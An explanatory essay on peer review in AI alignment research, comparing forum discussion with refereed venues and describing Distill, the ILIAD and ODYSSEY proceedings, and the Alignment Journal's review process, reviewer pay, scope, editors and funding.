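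Arvan and colleagues also assume that papers would get more reviews on average, since reviews would stay public instead of disappearing when a journal rejects a paper. But a higher average doesn't mean that reviews are spread evenly. Suppose a field has 100 papers, enough time for 300 reviews, and reviewers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If a journal gives each paper three reviews, it judges about 78 papers correctly. On a forum, ten popular papers might get 21 reviews each and the other 90 only one. The forum would judge nearly all the popular papers correctly, but only about 73 of the 100 overall.

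The examples that Arvan and colleagues give have the same problem, because they involve claims sensational enough to attract readers. In 2007 a physicist without an academic post put a proposed theory of everything on arXiv, and physicists discussed it on blogs and in further papers until they agreed that it was flawed. In 2012 mathematicians began a similar discussion of about 500 pages by Shinichi Mochizuki, who claimed to have proved a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Arvan and colleagues admit that there is no systematic evidence on how much discussion an ordinary preprint gets.

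### The missing comparison

No study has put the same alignment papers through both forum discussion and peer review and compared the results. Some papers have gone through both, but their authors chose where to send them and when. An author's impression of which comments were more useful also doesn't reliably show which system finds more errors.

A fair test would need papers with known errors. Li describes a study in which researchers planted errors in clinical trials and counted how many of them human and AI reviewers found. Researchers could similarly plant errors in a set of alignment papers, send half of the papers to three referees each, post the other half on a closed copy of the Forum, and count the errors found after two months. The closed copy would keep the planted errors from misleading the public, but its readers would know they were in an experiment and would probably look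 harder than usual.

A cheaper option is for researchers to collect alignment papers and posts that their authors later corrected, and find out whether a referee, a commenter or a colleague with an early draft had noticed the mistake first. They would need access to confidential reviews and private documents, and would miss any mistake that nobody has found yet.

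## Attempts to build a peer-reviewed venue for alignment

Alignment researchers have begun to build refereed venues, starting with a small conference proceedings in 2024 and then a journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026. Both projects drew on Distill, an admired web journal that stopped publishing in 2021.

### Distill

Distill began in 2017 and published machine-learning research as web pages, often with diagrams that readers could manipulate. It mattered most to interpretability. In 2020, for example, it started a series of articles on how small groups of neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves and other shapes.

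Distill's volunteer editors announced a hiatus in July 2021 because they were burnt out and had come to doubt that Distill should be a journal at all. Much of their work was helping authors improve articles, which made it hard to judge those articles impartially afterwards. The editors had also written some of the best-known articles themselves, which was awkward for a venue that was supposed to be neutral. And authors who could make an interactive article could publish it on their own website instead, as Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes one of Distill's founders, has done since late 2021.

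A shortage of readers was not one of these reasons. A later journal could attract excellent papers and still fail in the same way if its editors had too much to do.

### A trial at two conferences

ILIAD, a conference for alignment theorists, first met in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024, with about 120 people. Its organisers wanted to publish proceedings because no academic journal was a good fit for conceptual and mathematical work on alignment. Their progress report, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, mentions several warnings that this would be an enormous amount of work. They went ahead partly because they believed that a conference followed by a journal had helped game theory and cybernetics, though cybernetics is a doubtful example.

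The organisers' main worry was that too few people would submit papers. Enough did, and the first issue contained nine workshop papers, which the organisers judged to be generally good. But it took more than eight months to appear. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had other commitments and little experience of reviewing, and they found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They thought the process should have taken two months at most.

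The organisers changed most of this for the second issue, which accompanied the ODYSSEY conference in August 2025. They aimed to finish reviewing within two months, posted submissions publicly and let anyone send in a review. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and one reviewer per paper could earn another $100 by writing a summary for readers. The organisers put the total at about $850 a paper, from 2.5 reviews averaging $300 each plus the summary.

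The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. This could mean that payment works only for the part of the job it is tied to. The organisers acknowledge that the conference date could also have motivated people. When they described these results, they had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the payments.

The proceedings were non-archival, so authors could publish the same paper elsewhere. This made it less risky to submit to an unknown venue, but it meant the trial didn't show whether authors would publish their best work only there. Expecting about 25 submissions, the organisers planned to mentor authors as well as judge their papers, a combination that had troubled Distill's editors. They intended to separate the two roles if the proceedings grew.

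### Summaries by reviewers

The organisers were most pleased with the trial's reviewer abstracts. Each accepted paper at ODYSSEY appeared with the authors' abstract and another by a reviewer, who could use material from the whole review discussion. Journals usually publish only the fact that they accepted a paper, even after experts have spent several days reading it. The instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe specific faults instead of calling something weak.

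The results are franker than most abstracts. One paper showed that very wide neural networks with random weights behave almost like random functions if their activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) has a certain property. Its anonymous reviewer called this a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a paper on decision theory, warned that readers expecting new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution was to clarify concepts. A third reviewer pointed out that a paper on how general abilities emerge in larger models did not explain why they emerge so abruptly.

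The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording of the reviewer's abstract, but very few did. This is encouraging, though the rules may partly explain it. Authors must accept the abstract, at least to the extent of not withdrawing the paper over it, so a reviewer who wants to avoid an argument has some reason to be gentle.

Reviewer abstracts could make certification more believable in a small field, where reviewers tend to know the authors. A signed abstract lets outsiders see who reviewed the paper and what they thought was wrong with it. Rejected papers don't benefit, because their reviews stay private and the next venue has to review them from scratch.

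### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, announced in early 2026, keeps the reviewer abstracts, which it now calls review summaries, and pays reviewers more. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly a research scientist at Australia's national science agency.

The managing editors chose a journal over a conference, although conferences have more prestige in machine learning. A conference brings people together, and its deadline makes everyone work faster. But authors may have to wait months for the deadline, and the organisers usually draft reviewers from the people who submitted papers. The editors wanted to publish continuously and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and they didn't want to organise an event as well.

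The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which serves a larger neighbouring field, has made a similar choice. On 29 October 2026 it switched from reviewing all its papers at once for an annual conference to taking submissions throughout the year. Simultaneous reviewing had meant choosing reviewers by availability more than expertise, and experience was lost when the programme chairs changed each year. Researchers will still present accepted papers at the next conference. Alignment theorists also have a conference, ILIAD, which the alignment journal describes as its sister project, but publishing in that journal doesn't guarantee a place on the programme.

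A submission to the Alignment Journal goes through these steps:

1. The author posts a preprint under their own name, then submits the paper.
2. An editor rejects it without review if it is plainly unsuitable.
3. Otherwise the Journal lists it publicly as under review, and anyone may volunteer to review it.
4. An action editor, who handles that one paper, picks the reviewers. Under the published plans, at most one is normally the author's suggestion.
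5. Anonymous reviewers send in reports, then discuss the paper privately with the author.
6. If the editors accept the paper, it appears with the review summary and, by default, the reviewers' names.

Volunteer reviewers are unusual, but some journals already use them. The physics journal *SciPost Physics* publishes a list of papers under review and invites reports from any researcher. PeerJ's *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers* covers papers whose authors have opted in, and states that volunteers need relevant qualifications and may not be chosen. Volunteers want to read the paper, which is also the main advantage forum commenters have over referees. But the people keenest to review a paper may include the author's friends and rivals. The managing editors think this bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest reviewers, but one partisan volunteer would still make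 up half of a two-person panel.

The rule on names gives cautious reviewers a reason to reject papers they are unsure about, because their names will appear on any bad paper they recommend, but they stay anonymous if they unfairly reject a good one. The managing editors recognise that a reviewer could still block a good paper without anyone finding out, as at most journals.

The public list also reveals rejections, since a paper that disappears from it without being published must have been rejected or withdrawn. Some authors may decide not to submit for this reason, although feedback on the idea was mostly positive.

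Unlike the proceedings, the Journal is archival, though it considers papers that substantially extend a conference or workshop paper. The preprint must be on arXiv or one of four other repositories, except for types of paper that the appropriate repository won't take, such as the position papers and surveys that arXiv now turns away. In those cases, authors can explain the problem when they submit.

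Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The venue also plans to give reviewers an AI report on the paper, costing roughly $30, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence them. Riedel expected that editors could at first reject poor submissions by hand, whether or not an AI had written them. It was unclear how soon the number of submissions would require automatic tools.

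### What a review would pay

The managing editors expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. As a starting point, they proposed a base of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and double the base for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, the base would be $500, or $1,000 for an excellent review, before the payments for finishing early and writing the summary.

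| | Standard review, on time | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | – | – | $500 |
| Early delivery | – | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | – | – | $300 |
| Total | $500 | $600 | $1,500 |

A paper with two reviewers earning $600 each and a third earning $1,500 would cost $2,700 to review, about three times what ODYSSEY paid. This is close to the $3,000 a paper that the managing editors considered reasonable. They compared it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, mostly in salaries. The comparison is fair, but reviewers of rejected papers also need paying. If the Journal accepted a third of the papers it sent out for review, it would spend about $9,000 on reviewers for each one it published.

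The formula rewards quality more than speed for long papers, but not for short ones. An excellent review of a 20-page paper earns $500 extra, while sending it three weeks early earns $300. The two bonuses are equal at 10 pages, and below that the bonus for speed is larger. This could matter in a journal whose editors want theorems, because a short proof can take as long to check as a long discussion. Paying per page also gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The managing editors thought this might be good, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

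They listed several other risks. Reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of quality, or suspect that favourable reviews pay better. Editors may be generous to friends. Other academics may think that alignment researchers have found another way to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best-placed reviewers can't take the money, including foreign students on US education visas and many people at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The Journal planned to let these reviewers direct the payment to a charity, which it admits is a weaker incentive.

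The most serious of these is that the same editor controls the quality payments and decides whether to accept the paper. A reviewer who can guess the editor's opinion has a reason to agree with it in the hope of getting the higher rate. The Journal could remove much of this incentive by having someone else grade the reviews. Its plans include the option of letting fellow reviewers divide the money, or of dropping payments altogether if the effects are bad.

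The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers but not its editors, so the managing editors want to keep the editors' workload down. Distill's problem was that its volunteer editors were exhausted. Unlike Distill, the Alignment Journal has a software lead and a head of operations to take over some of the work, but its unpaid editors will still have to find reviewers, judge their reports and settle disputes over summaries.

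### What it accepts and what it leaves out

The Journal requires that a paper's claims be correct, that the paper improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and that it be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment. It also asks for a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem qualifies, as does a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

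*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the first papers under review, examines when a person can safely let a panel of AI systems, none of which fully shares the person's goals, approve another AI's actions. Suppose the person cares equally about safety and speed, while one panel member cares only about safety and the other only about speed. If both honestly report that an action is an improvement by their own standards, it is both safer and faster, so it must be an improvement for the person too. If one vote were enough, the member that cares only about speed could approve something dangerous.

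According to the paper's general condition, a rule that tolerates k objections is safe exactly when, after removing any k reviewers, the person's utility is still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term that no possible action makes negative. In the example, this holds for k = 0 but not for k = 1. The result doesn't depend on current models, but it applies to a real panel only if someone can find out its members' utilities.

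Much other alignment research fails the test or lies outside the Journal's scope.

| Kind of work | The Journal's policy | Other places for it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and datasets | Rejects without review | Machine-learning conferences |
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do | Rejects unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance | Conferences, evaluators' own websites |
| Interpretability findings | Rejects unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish | Conferences, laboratories' own websites |
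| Training methods judged mainly by performance | Rejects if they have no principled basis | Conferences |
| Attacks and defences | Rejects if they don't engage with theory | Conferences |
| Position papers and surveys | Requires strong technical or conceptual content, or deep synthesis | Forums, public repositories |
| Governance, ethics and effects on society | Unlikely to review them for now | FAccT, IASEAI |

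These exclusions follow from the aim of filling a gap. Research on interpretability and on training models to behave as intended already made up 48 percent of the safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences, so most researchers on these topics have somewhere to publish. Alignment also already had a peer-reviewed outlet at a general AI conference, which devoted a volume of its January proceedings to a special track on the subject (AAAI, 2026).

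But under this policy, the Journal won't certify most of the results that outsiders are likely to act on. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its users needs a sound test of that model, and the results are of little use once the model is gone. The Journal does welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", which could cover some of these cases. Its editors will have to decide how to distinguish such studies from ordinary evaluations.

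Replications are also a gap. The Journal has less confidence in results that are hard to reproduce, and its review summaries are supposed to warn readers when authors haven't shared their code or data. It also wants counterexamples and refutations of published results. But when a reader asked about replications of experiments, a team member said there were no plans to accept them at the start, to keep the scope narrow. A successful replication of an important experiment would therefore probably have to be published elsewhere.

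One critic thought the venue's name was wrong, because much of the planned content was theoretical AI safety rather than work on giving AI systems human values. For instance, research on which kinds of AI are harmless regardless of their values would fit the scope but not the name.

### Speculative philosophy

Another reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the Journal would take speculative work, including ideas that were not yet clear even to their author. The managing editors were torn. They could review philosophy only if they had a good editor for it, and they feared that a new technical journal would seem to lack rigor if it didn't hold work to fairly objective standards. But they also wrote that a journal would be pointless if it left out the important research.

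The reader suggested that the Journal should be able to publish Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, an account of how to choose when others can predict one's choice. The reader conceded that his own more exploratory essays probably couldn't go in a journal.

The published scope partly settles this, since it includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is a senior editor. But the journal also requires arguments to be precise enough to be wrong, which still excludes the kind of writing the reader had in mind. That seems right for a journal, because referees can't check a claim that the author hasn't finished formulating, and the forums already publish such work. The drawback is that the journal won't certify early philosophical ideas at the stage when criticism could change them most.

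Philosophers will soon also be able to publish in *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (OSPAIC), a new annual volume with a conference in Washington in June 2027. Lazar, its executive editor, is quoted by Weinberg in *New* (2026) as saying that many philosophers of AI have had to work largely on their own, "without a real community around them". The conference is meant to help with that. OSPAIC bars papers written by AI, which is nearly the opposite of the rule at the other venue Lazar helps run.

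### Editors, funders and conflicts of interest

Eight senior editors decide what the Alignment Journal publishes, set its standards and hear appeals. Besides Lazar, they include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI; and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. The journal also has seven advisers, who have no say over individual papers. They include Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

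Deep learning and fairness researchers gained credibility from an established journal and a professional society. The Alignment Journal has no such host and relies on these people's reputations instead. Several of them were known for work in other subjects before they turned to alignment, which should help with sceptical academics. They also come from different parts of the field, which may help because they are less likely to share an author's blind spots.

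The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has contributed more money, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, provides help in kind. The Journal does not charge authors. It legally belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship, but is expected to become independent.

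A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support in the hope of making their evaluations more prestigious. A managing editor answered that the risk of bias, and of looking biased, was probably too great. Every paper by one of the company's employees would need a disclosure, and the Journal would have to keep editors and reviewers with ties to the company away from those papers. Donations from current or former employees were more likely and might be acceptable. Ideally the Journal would have many funders, as arXiv does.

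Refusing company money would not remove the companies' influence. At least four of the fifteen editors and advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI: the editor Benjamin Van Roy and the advisers Marcus Hutter, Victoria Krakovna and Tsimerman. A strong board would be hard to assemble without company employees, because the companies employ many of the field's best researchers. An adviser can also act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors, but this works only if the adviser has no stake in the complaint. A dispute over a paper that criticises OpenAI, for example, should not go to an OpenAI employee.

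One reader thought the announcement's language addressed the LessWrong community and not the academics the Journal also wanted, and listed phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". A managing editor replied that this was how the team talked, and promised more conventional wording. The later description of the scope is much closer to what a professor would expect from a journal. Language is a small problem compared with conflicts of interest, but a researcher from another discipline who feels like an outsider may never submit a paper or agree to review one.

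### Opening to everyone

When the managing editors announced the Journal, they expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They later invited selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone else in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open, as planned.

After submissions opened, the Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. One was the paper on AI panels, and another was about when an imperfect approximation of human values leads to disaster. A third extended a theorem that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveyed the weaknesses of more than twenty proposed ways to control a superintelligent AI.

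The Journal had not yet completed any reviews, so there was no way yet to tell whether it was faster than its predecessor. The managing editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but said from the start that the first ones would take longer. They have promised to release figures on turnaround, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. Whether the Journal continues will depend on the community's response, but accepted papers will stay online even if it closes.

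The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The survey paper had two of the three reviewers it needed, while the three more mathematical papers had one of their six. These numbers are too small to show much, but in one survey 75 percent of journal editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. A bonus for early delivery can speed up a review only after someone has agreed to write it.
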